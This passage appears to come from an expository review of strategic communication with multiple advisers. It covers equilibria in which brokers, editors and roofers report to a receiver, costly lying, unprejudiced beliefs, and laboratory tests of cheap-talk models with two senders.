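If the firm were bound to honesty, it would choose posteriors of 0.3 and 0.6. She would trade at these posteriors, but would do equally well by doing nothing. More informative research, with posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8, makes her trades profitable. The brokers can still report it honestly, because if they contradict each other, she does nothing and the firm earns nothing instead of $2.

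The brokers would prefer the vaguer research. But if either switches to it, the equilibrium can continue with babbling, where their messages are ignored and the firm gets nothing. This threat keeps them doing research that benefits her.

Atakan and colleagues prove that this is possible under fairly general conditions. Suppose the senders' commitment payoff is higher than their payoff when the receiver learns nothing, and that none of her actions is redundant. Then at almost every prior, some equilibrium makes her better off than without advice. With two states, this is true at every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

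They also prove a partial converse. If the senders could not gain from a binding promise of honesty at any prior, then the receiver gains nothing from their advice in any equilibrium, again assuming that no actions are redundant. If the exchange stopped paying the firm for the first investor's orders, the firm would lose a dollar for every dollar she gained, and she would gain nothing from the advice of either one broker or two.

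The outcome of the prosecutors' game can depend heavily on which equilibrium is played. In one equilibrium, the prosecutors use their favourite test and win 60% of cases. In another, they use a test that reveals the truth, and the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. In both, they report their results honestly because the judge acquits when their reports contradict each other. In a third equilibrium, she ignores them and convicts nobody, since babbling is possible whatever experiments the senders choose. The theorem shows only that the senders obtain their commitment payoff in some equilibrium, so they may end up with less.

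### Advisers with different interests

The two senders need not have identical preferences. Suppose one of the first investor's brokers cares only about the firm, while the other gives equal weight to the firm's profit and the investor's gain. Honesty is worth $4 to the second broker in either case, as the average of $3 and $5 after gloomy research and of −$2 and $10 after hopeful research. A contradiction leads to a trade of one share, on which the investor gains whatever the firm loses. That trade is worth nothing to the second broker, so he has even more reason to be honest than his colleague.

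This works for any weights. After either result, the punishment is no better than honesty for the first sender. It is also no better for the receiver, because honesty leads to her best action. So it is no better for someone whose payoff is a weighted average of theirs.

The homeowner's two roofers meet this condition even if one is more biased than the other. With squared losses, the less biased roofer's payoff is a weighted average of the other roofer's and the homeowner's, apart from a constant. Each roofer's expected loss is the homeowner's plus his own squared bias, so both would choose to learn the exact damage. The theorem then leads to full revelation, as in the earlier models of senders biased in the same direction. It does not guarantee this for a roofer and an assessor, because neither man's preferences lie between the other's and the homeowner's.

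### Who must be able to see the research

Atakan and colleagues show that the equilibrium still holds even if the investor does not know what research the brokers used, provided the brokers can observe each other's choice. When one broker switches to different research, both send a message that they would otherwise never send, and the investor responds as she would to a contradiction. She does so even if only one of them sends it, so the broker who switched cannot avoid the punishment by withholding it.

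The equilibrium also holds if she can observe their choices but they cannot observe each other's. If one broker switches away from the expected research, she listens only to the other, so the broker who switched gains nothing.

If nobody can observe what the brokers choose to learn, however, this equilibrium breaks down for the first investor. A broker could read the shared research and also secretly find out what the price will do. Suppose the research is gloomy and he learns that the price will fall. Reporting the gloomy result would cost the firm $42. If he contradicts his colleague instead, the investor probably buys a share, and the firm expects to gain $8. No other response to contradictions would solve the problem, for the same reason that the brokers could not honestly report the whole truth.

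### Identical information and joint lies

The result also requires that the senders can obtain perfectly correlated information, as the two doctors do when they read the same laboratory results. Atakan and colleagues let senders choose independent information too, as long as they can choose identical information. If the brokers sometimes misread the research, with both kinds of misreading equally likely, the investor's belief after a conflict would be 0.45 instead of 0.4, and she would buy one share. A broker would then gain by lying about gloomy research.

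Atakan and colleagues see a trade-off in designing a committee, because experts who know different things can teach the receiver more but are harder to check against each other.

The second broker must also not hear what the first said. In an early version of the paper, Atakan and colleagues point out that the receiver can consult the senders one after the other, as long as she tells the second nothing informative about the first one's message. If the second broker heard his colleague describe gloomy research as hopeful, he would agree, because agreeing would earn the firm $28 and contradicting him would earn it only $2.

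The brokers could achieve the same result with private reports if they arranged their lies beforehand. Both could call gloomy research hopeful and hopeful research gloomy. While the investor believed them, the firm would earn $28 or $48 instead of $3 or −$2. Neither broker would want to break the agreement, because a lone honest report would cause a contradiction. Like the two roofers, the brokers have no conflict of interest that would prevent a joint lie. If the investor suspected such an arrangement, she would have no reason to trust matching reports, and the brokers would lose the benefit of agreeing.

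## News sources for whom lying is costly

The roofers, committee members and brokers could all lie without penalty. A newspaper that prints a false figure may lose readers or be successfully sued, and it usually risks more the further the figure is from the truth. Its reports are then not cheap talk, because what it prints directly affects its payoff.

Suppose a mayor must decide whether to build a tram line. The state is the tram's net benefit to the town, and she wants to build only if it is positive. The editors of the town's two newspapers know the exact benefit and publish at the same time. The pro-tram editor wants the tram unless it would leave the town more than $1 million worse off, while the anti-tram editor wants it only if it would leave the town more than $1 million better off.

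### Evidence that can be hidden but not forged

Editors who can print only genuine documents can hide the truth by leaving some out, but they cannot contradict it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies decision makers who depend on such evidence.

The mayor then learns what she needs to know from editors with opposing interests. If the tram would benefit the town, the pro-tram editor can prove that she should build it, and if it would lose money, the anti-tram editor can prove that. Sanesi and Vaccari's *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* shows that she therefore makes the right decision in every equilibrium. Babbling cannot be an equilibrium, because the editor who wants the same decision as she does could always print the proof.

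She may not need the second editor. If she knows that the pro-tram editor has all the documents, she can treat his silence as bad news, and he will then print the proof whenever the tram is worthwhile. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker and is not generally enough for one who lacks these advantages. A later study, *Investment in concealable information*, adds that a decision maker may prefer one biased expert even when an opposed one is available.

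### Free claims and only two actions

The homeowner could deter a roofer and an assessor from lying by ordering far more or far less work than either wanted. The mayor can only build or not build, so whenever the editors disagree, one of them gets what he wants. So if the editors can print anything without penalty, no equilibrium leads the mayor to the right decision in every state.

A second editor doesn't necessarily help either. If the mayor ignores the anti-tram editor, that editor may as well babble, and if he babbles, the mayor is right to ignore him. Every outcome that is possible with one editor therefore remains possible with two. Sanesi and Vaccari point out that no one can prove that competition helps in every cheap-talk equilibrium.

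This argument fails if lying itself makes an editor worse off. An editor whom the mayor ignores would then print the truth, which would give her a reason to read him.

### Why the editors cannot always be honest

*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposed senders in this intermediate case. Suppose misstating the benefit by x million dollars costs an editor x² million dollars. A lie of $200,000 then costs $40,000, and a lie of $1 million costs $1 million.

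A claim is credible if making it falsely would cost the editor more than he could gain. If the tram would lose money, having it built is worth less than $1 million to the pro-tram editor, but reporting a $1 million benefit would cost him more than that. So if he reports a benefit of at least $1 million, the mayor can trust that the tram would not lose money.

The editors cannot both be honest all the time, because small lies cost them too little. Suppose they were, and consider what the mayor would do if the pro-tram editor printed a gain of $100,000 and the anti-tram editor printed a loss of $100,000. If she would build, the pro-tram editor would lie whenever the true figure was the loss, because the lie would cost him $40,000 and get him a tram worth $900,000 to him. If she would not build, the anti-tram editor would lie whenever the true figure was the gain.

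The mayor can still make the right decision every time in an equilibrium where one editor lies. The anti-tram editor always prints the truth. The pro-tram editor prints $1 million whenever the benefit is between zero and $1 million, and the truth otherwise. The mayor builds only if the pro-tram editor claims at least $1 million. His exaggerations don't deceive her, because she can read the exact benefit in the other newspaper.

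### Two matching reports that should not occur

Suppose the benefit is $300,000. In this equilibrium, the pro-tram editor overstates it by $700,000, which costs him $490,000. He could save that money by printing $300,000, as his rival does. The two reports would then match, but they would still be a contradiction in the sense used throughout this report, because the pro-tram editor is never supposed to print that figure.

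The pro-tram editor will keep exaggerating only if the mayor refuses to build when both newspapers report a gain of $300,000. To refuse, she must believe that the tram would probably lose money, which would mean that both editors had departed from their strategies. She must also believe that the anti-tram editor told a costly lie that made the tram look better.

*Unprejudiced beliefs* rule this out. If one sender's deviation could explain a surprising set of messages, the receiver gives no weight to states in which more than one sender must have deviated. Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey introduced the idea in *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (1991).

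Here, the matching reports could result from a single deviation, in which the benefit is $300,000 and the pro-tram editor has stopped exaggerating. The mayor should therefore build. But if the mayor builds even when the editor doesn't exaggerate, the editor has no reason to exaggerate, so this is not an equilibrium.

Vaccari proves that the same reasoning rules out every equilibrium in which the mayor always decides correctly, provided that a higher figure never makes her less willing to build. An editor who is going to lose anyway won't take on the cost of lying, so his report reveals the state. His rival can then rely on that report and stop lying too. But if both are honest, small lies become profitable again. Every equilibrium without randomization leads to correct decisions, so none of those survives either.

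Requiring unprejudiced beliefs would also rule out the homeowner's fully revealing equilibrium with a roofer and an assessor, because she could no longer justify an action outside the range between their two figures. Acting on the lower of two roofers' reports is consistent with unprejudiced beliefs.

*Strategic stability of equilibria in multi-sender signaling games* (Vida and Honryo, 2021) illustrates the idea with a married couple looking for work. Either both are able or neither is, and each chooses a level of education. If the firm knew who was able, an able person would choose level 1 and get a payoff of 2. An able person who applies alone must choose level 4/3 to deter imitators, which reduces the payoff to 16/9.

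The couple could also both choose 4/3. But if the husband chose 1 and his wife still chose 4/3, a firm could infer from her education that both were able. A firm that doubted this would have to believe that both had deviated. With unprejudiced beliefs, each of them can therefore safely choose 1.

Vida and Honryo also show that, in almost all finite games of this kind, unprejudiced beliefs can support any outcome that passes *strategic stability*, a strict test of whether equilibria survive small mistakes. Some outcome always passes that test, so requiring unprejudiced beliefs never eliminates every equilibrium in these games.

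### Honest about extremes, unpredictable in the middle

Vaccari looks for more plausible equilibria in which the editors randomize. He requires that, when their recommendations conflict, a higher figure from either editor makes the mayor strictly more favourable to the tram. He calls the result a direct equilibrium and, in later work, an adversarial equilibrium.

The mayor follows whichever newspaper prints the more extreme figure if the editors are mirror images, as here, and gains and losses are equally likely. In general, she may need a larger claim from one editor than from the other to be persuaded, depending on their biases and costs of lying.

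When the tram would gain or lose more than about $390,000, both editors tell the truth. If it would lose $500,000, for example, the pro-tram editor would have to print a gain of $500,000 to offset an honest rival's report. That lie would cost him $1 million, but the tram is worth only $500,000 to him.

If the tram would lose $200,000, lying may pay. The formulas then give the following strategies.

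| Editor | Chance of printing the truth | What he prints otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-tram | 80% | A gain of $200,000 to $694,000 |
| Anti-tram | 20% | A loss of $200,000 to $694,000 |

The anti-tram editor lies more often, although the mayor ought to side with him. He exaggerates the loss to protect himself against his rival's lies. His strategy also means that the pro-tram editor breaks even, on average, with any lie in his range. Printing a gain of $200,000 costs the pro-tram editor $160,000 and gives him a one-in-five chance of winning the tram, which is worth $800,000 to him. Printing a gain of $694,000 costs him about $800,000 and always wins him the tram.

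Opposite recommendations now occur in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule determines what the mayor should believe when she sees them. In this example, however, the resulting beliefs do not support the rule she is meant to follow. When the tram would lose $200,000 and the pro-tram editor lies, he prints the more extreme figure about 68% of the time. The same is true when the tram would gain $200,000 and the anti-tram editor lies. Throughout the middle range, the liar prints the more extreme figure in more than half of the conflicts, so a mayor who understood the editors' strategies would distrust that figure.

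Suppose the benefit follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. Following the more extreme figure would cost her about $5,600 on average, compared with always knowing the truth. Ignoring the anti-tram editor and building whenever the other editor printed a gain would cost her only about $4,400. Her rule is therefore not a best response, so these strategies are not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in this example. Vaccari's equation correctly makes her indifferent between equal and opposite claims, but it does not ensure that a larger claim moves her in the right direction.

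Neither the argument against fully revealing equilibria nor Vaccari's application to legal procedure depends on these strategies. Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that a judge does better to hear two opposed parties than to investigate alone if the parties cannot forge evidence. In Vaccari's application, the parties can lie at a cost. If implausible beliefs are ruled out, they cannot always lead the judge to the right decision, so she does better to investigate alone if her investigation is accurate enough.

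### One sceptical reader

Sanesi and Vaccari compare how the mayor fares with one editor and with two. If only the pro-tram editor publishes, the outcome depends on how high a figure the mayor requires before she builds the tram. He prints that figure whenever the truth is lower and he gains more from the tram than he loses by lying.

| Smallest claim that persuades her | Loss-making trams she builds | Her expected loss |
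|---|---|---|
| $390,000 | Those losing up to $390,000 | $29,000 |
| $700,000 | Those losing up to $196,000 | $7,600 |
| $1 million | None | $0 |

A sufficiently sceptical mayor therefore makes the right decision with only one biased source. This would not work under cheap talk, because the source could meet any demand at no cost. Here, meeting the mayor's demand is costly, and the source won't bear that cost if the tram would lose money.

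A sceptical mayor may do better with one newspaper than with two, because a second editor can undermine this scepticism. With one newspaper, the mayor can respond to an unexpected report of a $300,000 gain by suspecting a loss. If the other newspaper, which opposes the tram, reports the same gain, that suspicion is no longer plausible.

To compare the two cases, Sanesi and Vaccari must decide which equilibrium to expect in each. A standard test for games with one sender rules out none of the equilibria in the table, so they add a requirement that a figure should not become more persuasive merely because the editor uses it often. If $700,000 gives the mayor a clear reason to build, $699,000 should too. The editor would then print the lower figure to save money, and the same reasoning would apply to that figure. Only the equilibrium at $390,000 remains, because the mayor is indifferent there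 and can refuse to build after a slightly smaller claim.

Sanesi and Vaccari acknowledge that this requirement is an assumption and does not follow from Bayes' rule. It makes one editor look as uninformative as possible within the family of equilibria they consider, which favours competition.

### Why the second editor's costs matter

With two editors, their criterion selects Vaccari's adversarial equilibrium. They conclude that the mayor is better off with two editors than with one if the second has the opposite bias of equal size and costs of lying at least as high as the first's. The proof assumes that the mayor responds optimally to conflicting reports, so the problem with her rule leaves this conclusion in doubt.

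The main result is that, for any given bias, a second editor helps if lying costs him enough. A simpler argument for this avoids the disputed strategies. Suppose each lie costs the anti-tram editor 100 times as much as before. He will never pay more for a lie than stopping the tram is worth to him, so when the tram's benefit is just above zero, he understates it by at most about $100,000.

The mayor could then build whenever he reports no loss. She would make the wrong decision only if the true benefit was between zero and about $95,000, and her expected loss would be at most $1,800. Her expected loss in equilibrium can be no higher than this, provided that higher figures never count against the tram. With the pro-tram editor alone, she would lose $29,000 in the equilibrium that Sanesi and Vaccari select.

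The comparison changes if she would have been more sceptical of a single editor. For each one-editor equilibrium in which she sometimes errs, adding a second editor helps if the cost of lying is high enough. But no single finite cost is high enough for all these equilibria, because her loss with one editor can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Sanesi and Vaccari conclude that having several news sources and holding them accountable are complementary. A second newspaper helps most when it can expose the first one's lies and would face heavy penalties for its own.

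### When better decisions make the group worse off

The mayor cares only about the town's net benefit, but the editors also gain or lose from her decision. Total welfare is the sum of all three payoffs minus the costs of lying. Helping her decide correctly can reduce this total.

This example adapts a numerical illustration from Sanesi and Vaccari to the tram. If the mayor builds, the pro-tram editor gains $800,000 more than the town does, and the anti-tram editor gains $100,000 less. Misstating the town's gain by x million dollars costs the pro-tram editor 17.5x² million dollars. If only he publishes, he reports a gain of $100,000 whenever the true figure is between a $100,000 loss and a $100,000 gain, and the mayor builds.

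Suppose building the tram would cost the town $50,000 and the anti-tram editor $150,000, but would be worth $750,000 to the pro-tram editor. Together, the three would gain $550,000 before subtracting the cost of the lie.

| Effect of the single editor's lies, compared with full information | Average amount |
|---|---|
| Combined gain from the trams built by mistake | $21,900 |
| Cost of lying | $18,600 |
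| Net gain in total welfare | $3,300 |

The mayor herself loses about $2,000 on average. If a second editor for whom lying is very costly starts publishing, the mayor's decisions approach those she would make with full information. She recovers almost all of the $2,000, but total welfare falls by about $3,300, or 0.2%.

This conflict arises because the mayor ignores the editors' stakes, and it can also arise under cheap talk. With payoffs of this form, Sanesi and Vaccari prove that total welfare is higher with only the first editor if his bias is more than three times the second editor's and lying is costly enough for both. If the second editor's bias is at least as large as the first's, competition is better for both the mayor and the group when the second editor's cost of lying is high.

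## Laboratory tests of advice from two senders

Vespa and Wilson tested whether people find Battaglini's solution for two issues when nobody explains it to them. They recruited 249 students at New York University, 165 of whom took part in the three main treatments.

### Two issues on two circles

An experiment cannot exactly reproduce Battaglini's unlimited budgets, because nobody can draw a number from an unlimited range with every number equally likely. If the experimenters drew from a bell curve instead, receivers might weigh the advice against what was likely beforehand. If they drew from a square, two reports could contradict each other by together implying a point outside it.

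Vespa and Wilson avoided both problems by making the state a point on each of two circles. On a circle, 370 degrees is the same position as 10 degrees, so every pair of reports implies a possible state. Full revelation is certain to be an equilibrium in this setting if neither bias is longer than about 100 degrees, and the biases in the experiment were about 60 degrees.

In each round, the computer picked a whole number of degrees on each circle, which gives 129,600 equally likely states. Two senders saw the state, and each recommended a point on both circles. The receiver, who knew the senders' biases but not the state, saw their recommendations and then chose a point on each circle. A player earned $20 if the receiver's choice matched his or her ideal exactly, and $8 less for every 45 degrees of distance, down to a minimum of $5. The experimenters paid each student for two randomly selected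 rounds.

The students played 15 rounds in changing groups, spending five rounds in each role. In five more rounds, everyone acted as a receiver and responded to recommendations that other groups had sent earlier. The original senders earned nothing from these choices, so receivers had no reason to be generous to them.

In the unrotated treatment, each sender is biased on one circle and unbiased on the other. The other two treatments rotate both biases by the same angle and leave their lengths almost unchanged. In the fully rotated treatment, the biases point in the same directions as the coastal and inland members' biases of (−1, 1) and (1, 1). In theory, the rotation should make no difference, because Battaglini's method works in all three treatments.

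Vespa and Wilson used a percentage they call efficiency to measure how much the receivers learned. It is 100% if the receiver always chooses the exact state and 0% if she does no better than under babbling, where she would miss the state by about 138 degrees on average. The table gives the results for the last five rounds, with biases in degrees.

| Treatment | First sender's bias | Second sender's bias | Efficiency | Average error |
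|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | (0, 60) | (60, 0) | 77% | 32 degrees |
| Partly rotated | (−30, 50) | (50, 30) | 56% | 61 degrees |
| Fully rotated | (−45, 45) | (45, 45) | 39% | 84 degrees |

Receivers chose the exact state in 58 of 240 cases in the unrotated treatment and in 1 of 665 cases across the two rotated treatments.

### How to undo two exaggerations

Suppose the state is (100, 200) in the fully rotated treatment. The first sender wants a lower number on the first circle and a higher one on the second. He exaggerates by 60 degrees on each and recommends (40, 260). The second sender wants higher numbers on both circles, exaggerates by 90 degrees on each, and recommends (190, 290).

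The receiver does not know how much either sender exaggerates, but she can work it out. On the first circle the senders exaggerate in opposite directions, so the gap of 150 degrees between their recommendations is the sum of the two exaggerations. On the second circle they exaggerate in the same direction, so the gap of 30 degrees is the difference. The exaggerations must therefore be 60 and 90 degrees, and she can subtract them to recover (100, 200).

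She can get the same answer by starting from the average recommendation on each circle and subtracting half the gap on the other circle:

first circle: 115 − ½ × 30 = 100

second circle: 275 − ½ × 150 = 200.

The predicted weight on the other circle's gap is thus −0.5. The same reasoning gives about −0.44 in the partly rotated treatment and zero in the unrotated one, where the receiver only has to follow the unbiased sender on each circle.

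A receiver who treated the circles as separate problems might choose the average, 115, on the first. On the second, she might take the lower recommendation, 260, and subtract the known bias of 45 to get 215. She would miss the state by about 21 degrees and earn $16.23 instead of $20.

### Where the information was lost

The senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Their average recommendations were close to their own ideal points, and how much they exaggerated did not depend on the state. In the unrotated treatment, 82% of exaggerations were within 10 degrees of the predicted direction. The share fell to 59% in the partly rotated treatment and 49% in the fully rotated one.

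The receivers' behaviour differed more from the prediction. Vespa and Wilson estimated how strongly a receiver's choice on each circle responded to the gap on the other circle.

| Treatment | Predicted weight | Estimate, first circle | Estimate, second circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Partly rotated | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Fully rotated | −0.50 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

In the rotated treatments, none of the estimates differs significantly from zero, and all are far from the prediction. Receivers did not use what a disagreement on one issue revealed about the other.

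Receivers were more skilful within each circle. When the senders were biased in opposite directions, most receivers averaged the two recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased sender. When both senders were biased in the same direction, 51% of receivers in the partly rotated treatment and 62% in the fully rotated one started from the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. This resembles the homeowner's rule of acting on the lower of two roofers' reports.

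The same habits explain why the unrotated treatment succeeded. The less biased sender on each circle has no bias there, so a receiver who weights senders by their biases follows him completely, as the equilibrium requires. About half the receivers did so, which they could do without understanding why Battaglini's method works.

Vespa and Wilson emphasize the receivers' failure to connect the two issues. But judging from their figures, this failure alone seems to account for a fairly small part of the loss. Given the senders' actual recommendations, a receiver who used both circles' gaps could have reached an efficiency of 81% in the partly rotated treatment and 72% in the fully rotated one, compared with 75% and 59% under the best simple rule that treated the circles separately. The shortfall from 100% therefore divides as follows, in percentage points.

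| Source of the loss | Partly rotated | Fully rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular exaggeration by senders | 19 | 28 |
| Ignoring the link between the circles | 6 | 13 |
| Other mistakes by receivers | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 61 |

Some of the other mistakes come from the use of circles, which prevented contradictions but allowed a large error that could not occur on a straight scale. Suppose the state on the first circle is 100 and the senders exaggerate by 90 and 110 degrees in opposite directions, so they recommend 10 and 210. The middle of the longer arc between these points is 110, which is close to the truth. The middle of the shorter arc is 290, almost directly opposite the truth. Receivers in the fully rotated treatment chose a point on the wrong arc in 28% of cases.

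Vespa and Wilson suggest that a policymaker who controls the terms of a debate could turn a rotated problem into an unrotated one, for instance by asking about the total of the two budgets and the gap between them instead of about each budget.

### Asking each sender a single question

An experiment by Lai and colleagues provides some evidence for this suggestion. They assigned 492 students at National Taiwan University to one of eight games, which each student played for 50 rounds. Students kept the same role throughout, but their groups changed. They earned about US$28 on average.

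The state was either left or right and either up or down, with all four combinations equally likely. The receiver chose one of the four combinations and earned 50 points if it matched the state, but at most 20 otherwise. Each sender earned 20 points if the receiver's choice matched the state and at least 50 from some other choice. The payoffs gave the first sender a reason to be honest about left and right if the second was honest about up and down, and gave the second a reason to be honest about up and down if the first was honest about left and right.

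In some games, each sender recommended a complete action, such as "left and up". In others, the first sender could say only "left" or "right" and the second only "up" or "down". The table shows how often receivers matched the state in the last 30 rounds. A receiver who guessed at random would succeed 25% of the time.

| Game | Complete recommendations | One answer from each sender |
|---|---|---|
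| One sender, basic payoffs | 39% | |
| Two senders, basic payoffs | 48% | 84% |
| Two senders, diagonal question | 46% | 84% |
| One sender, aligned payoffs | 45% | |
| Two senders, aligned payoffs | 73% | |

A second sender helped in both comparisons, but restricting what the senders could say helped more. The reason is clearest when the state is left and down. With the basic payoffs, the first sender's favourite action is then right and up, which earns him 60 points. When he could recommend a complete action, he recommended this one 47% of the time and the correct one 26%.

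Suppose the first sender recommended right and up, while the second truthfully recommended left and down. A receiver who followed Battaglini's method would take "right" from the first sender and "down" from the second, and the first sender would earn nothing. Receivers who saw these two recommendations did this 52% of the time, but 33% of the time they chose the first sender's favourite action. Lai and colleagues calculate that recommending right and up earned the first sender 21.2 points on average in this state, almost exactly what he earned by recommending the correct action. When he could say only "left" or "right", he could not ask for his favourite action, and he told the truth 89% of the time.

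With the aligned payoffs, each sender's favourite action was always correct on his own question. At least 75% of the time under these payoffs, receivers combined complete recommendations as Battaglini's method requires, even when the two recommendations had nothing in common. Receivers seem to have understood that the senders had less reason to mislead them.

In the diagonal games, the first sender had a reason to be honest only about whether the state belonged to the pair "left and up or right and down" or to the other pair. This question is less natural, but that made no difference once each sender could give only one answer. A receiver who heard "left and up or right and down" from the first sender and "up" from the second nearly always chose left and up. People can therefore combine answers that cut across two issues. The receivers in Vespa and Wilson's rotated treatments had a harder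 task, because they had to find the useful part of each recommendation themselves and had far more states to choose from.

### A pair of reports that fits no state

With four states and one answer from each sender, every pair of answers described a possible state. Lai and colleagues then removed the state "right and down", as a policy limit might, but let the senders choose from the same messages as before. If the first sender said "right" and the second said "down", the receiver knew that at least one of them had not told the truth.

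If only one sender lied, either the state is right and up and the second sender lied, or it is left and down and the first sender lied. The table shows what the liar earns in each case, compared with 20 points for honesty, and how often receivers chose each response.

| Receiver's response | Second sender, if he lied | First sender, if he lied | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and up | 15 | 15 | 21% |
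| Right and up | 20 | 60 | 43% |
| Left and down | 60 | 20 | 34% |

Only "left and up" leaves both possible liars worse off. To keep both honest, the receiver must choose it at least 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, with the rest divided equally between the other two responses, each liar expects

0.8 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 20,

which is what he gets from honesty. Full revelation is therefore an equilibrium, but only if the receiver thinks that the state may well be left and up. In that state, both senders would have lied at once. Unprejudiced beliefs would rule this out, since a single lie is enough to explain what she heard.

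The receivers rarely responded as the equilibrium requires. At the frequencies in the table, the second sender earned about 32 points from a lie and the first sender about 36. At the end of the session, Lai and colleagues asked the players what the state would be after "right" and "down", and offered a prize for a correct prediction. No receiver answered left and up.

The senders took advantage of this. When the state was left and down, the first sender told the truth 40% of the time, compared with 89% when all four states were possible. When it was right and up, the second sender's rate of truth-telling fell from 79% to 41%. The second drop was not statistically significant, because the senders in one of the four sessions still told the truth 90% of the time.

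The share of rounds in which the messages and the action all matched the state fell from 84% to 50%. The share in which the action matched the state, regardless of the messages, fell from 84% to 67%, even though guessing is easier with three states than with four.

This is direct evidence for Battaglini's objection that some punishments depend on beliefs nobody would hold. It does not show that every punishment after a contradiction would fail. In this game, the only response that could deter both senders required the receiver to suspect that both had lied, while the homeowner with two roofers has to suspect only one lie.

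### Exaggeration on a single issue

When two senders advise on a single issue, the receiver cannot ask them separate questions, and the senders may also keep their biases secret. Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, studied this case at the University of Pittsburgh. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. One sender wanted an action up to 50 lower than the state and the other wanted one up to 50 higher. The computer drew new biases each round and showed each sender only his own.

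The senders could report any number from −150 to 150, and receivers usually chose something close to the average of the two reports. Averaging is reasonable when a receiver can't tell which sender has exaggerated more, but it encourages both to exaggerate. Suppose the state is 0, the higher-biased sender wants an action of 20, and his rival wants −20. If the first sender expects a report of −30, he should report 70 to make the average 20. The rival's best response to 70 is −110, and the first sender's best response to that is 150, the highest number he can send.

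In the experiment, exaggeration grew over the 24 to 32 rounds, though not this quickly. Of the 66 senders, 56 sent their least exaggerated report before their most exaggerated one. Receivers' decisions became worse because the biases were random and receivers kept averaging the reports. They did not know the biases, unlike the receivers in the legislative experiment, so the exaggeration was harder to undo.

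Minozzi and Woon also tested whether a dislike of lying kept senders honest. In some sessions, the instructions called the senders "lobbyists" and the receiver "the Legislator", on the theory that people feel freer to lie when they play lobbyists. In the first round, reports in these sessions depended more on the sender's bias than reports in the other sessions did, but this difference had disappeared by the last round. The difference was statistically significant only after Minozzi and Woon controlled for how much each sender's earlier opponents had exaggerated. They conclude that competition crowds out the reluctance to lie.

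A companion article, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), compares behaviour with equilibrium more closely. The theory predicts *jamming*, in which a sender chooses his report to counter his opponent's and leave the receiver unsure whom to believe. The equilibrium predicted behaviour poorly. Senders revealed more than predicted, but communication gradually broke down as they exaggerated more. They seemed to know that they had to exaggerate, but responded too little to their own biases and to their opponents' past reports. Models in which players learn from experience or think only a few steps ahead explained the pattern only in part.

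### Whether a second sender helps

Later work is no more encouraging about competition alone. *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) compared communication with and without competing senders, using a model in which people are averse to lying and deceiving. This aversion increased welfare, but competition did not. Competing senders lied a great deal, and receivers failed to recognize it. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari) set up a similar comparison for senders who pay to misreport, like the editors of the two newspapers.

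A second sender may also change how people understand the same words. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, found that competition can have this effect. The experiment was about promises rather than advice on a state, but the finding matters for advice too. If everyone expects competing advisers to exaggerate, a moderate claim may sound like an admission of weakness.

These findings are consistent with the gains observed in Taiwan from adding a second sender, which were largest when the payoffs left each sender with a question he had no reason to lie about. When two senders with opposing biases advise on a single issue, each has a reason to lie about it, so the receiver has to judge how much each has exaggerated.

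### Inexperienced players and short games

When theory allows several equilibria, experiments can show which responses come naturally to people new to the problem. This makes students suitable for testing whether a belief is implausible. If receivers in Taiwan had readily concluded that both senders had lied, Battaglini's objection would have been much weaker.

A short experiment gives limited evidence about where play would eventually settle. Vespa and Wilson's students each acted as a sender ten times and as a receiver ten times. When the rotated treatments ended, senders could still have gained by exaggerating more, so their behaviour was not in equilibrium. Vespa and Wilson do not know whether longer play would have led to something like babbling or to a partly informative equilibrium. In an extra treatment, students spent 15 final rounds as receivers instead of five, and the results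 changed little. But these receivers were responding to old recommendations, so senders could not adapt to what they did.

Behavior was also still changing in the other experiments, though in different directions. In Taiwan, receivers in the basic game with complete recommendations matched the state in 48% of the last 30 rounds and 58% of the last ten. In Pittsburgh, exaggeration was still growing late in the session. The rate of full revelation after 30 or 50 rounds is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate for experienced players.

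Changing the groups after each round also removes most of the reasons to build a reputation. This brings the experiments closer to the theory, which usually covers a single encounter, but makes them less like a legislature that hears from the same committee members for years.

Professional advisers and their listeners may behave differently from students. A legislature's staff could learn to compare reports across issues, which the receivers in New York did not learn to do, but experienced lobbyists might also find profitable lies sooner. The high success rate in Taiwan also depended on the experimenters, who had worked out which question each sender would answer honestly and had removed every other message, work that a legislature would have to do itself.

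Minozzi and Woon (2024), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, point out that most such experiments limit what senders can say, and that this may encourage them to exaggerate more than they otherwise would. A sender who can report only a number has few ways to influence the receiver besides making it larger or smaller, while one who can use ordinary language can also give reasons, admit doubt, or explain why the other sender is wrong.
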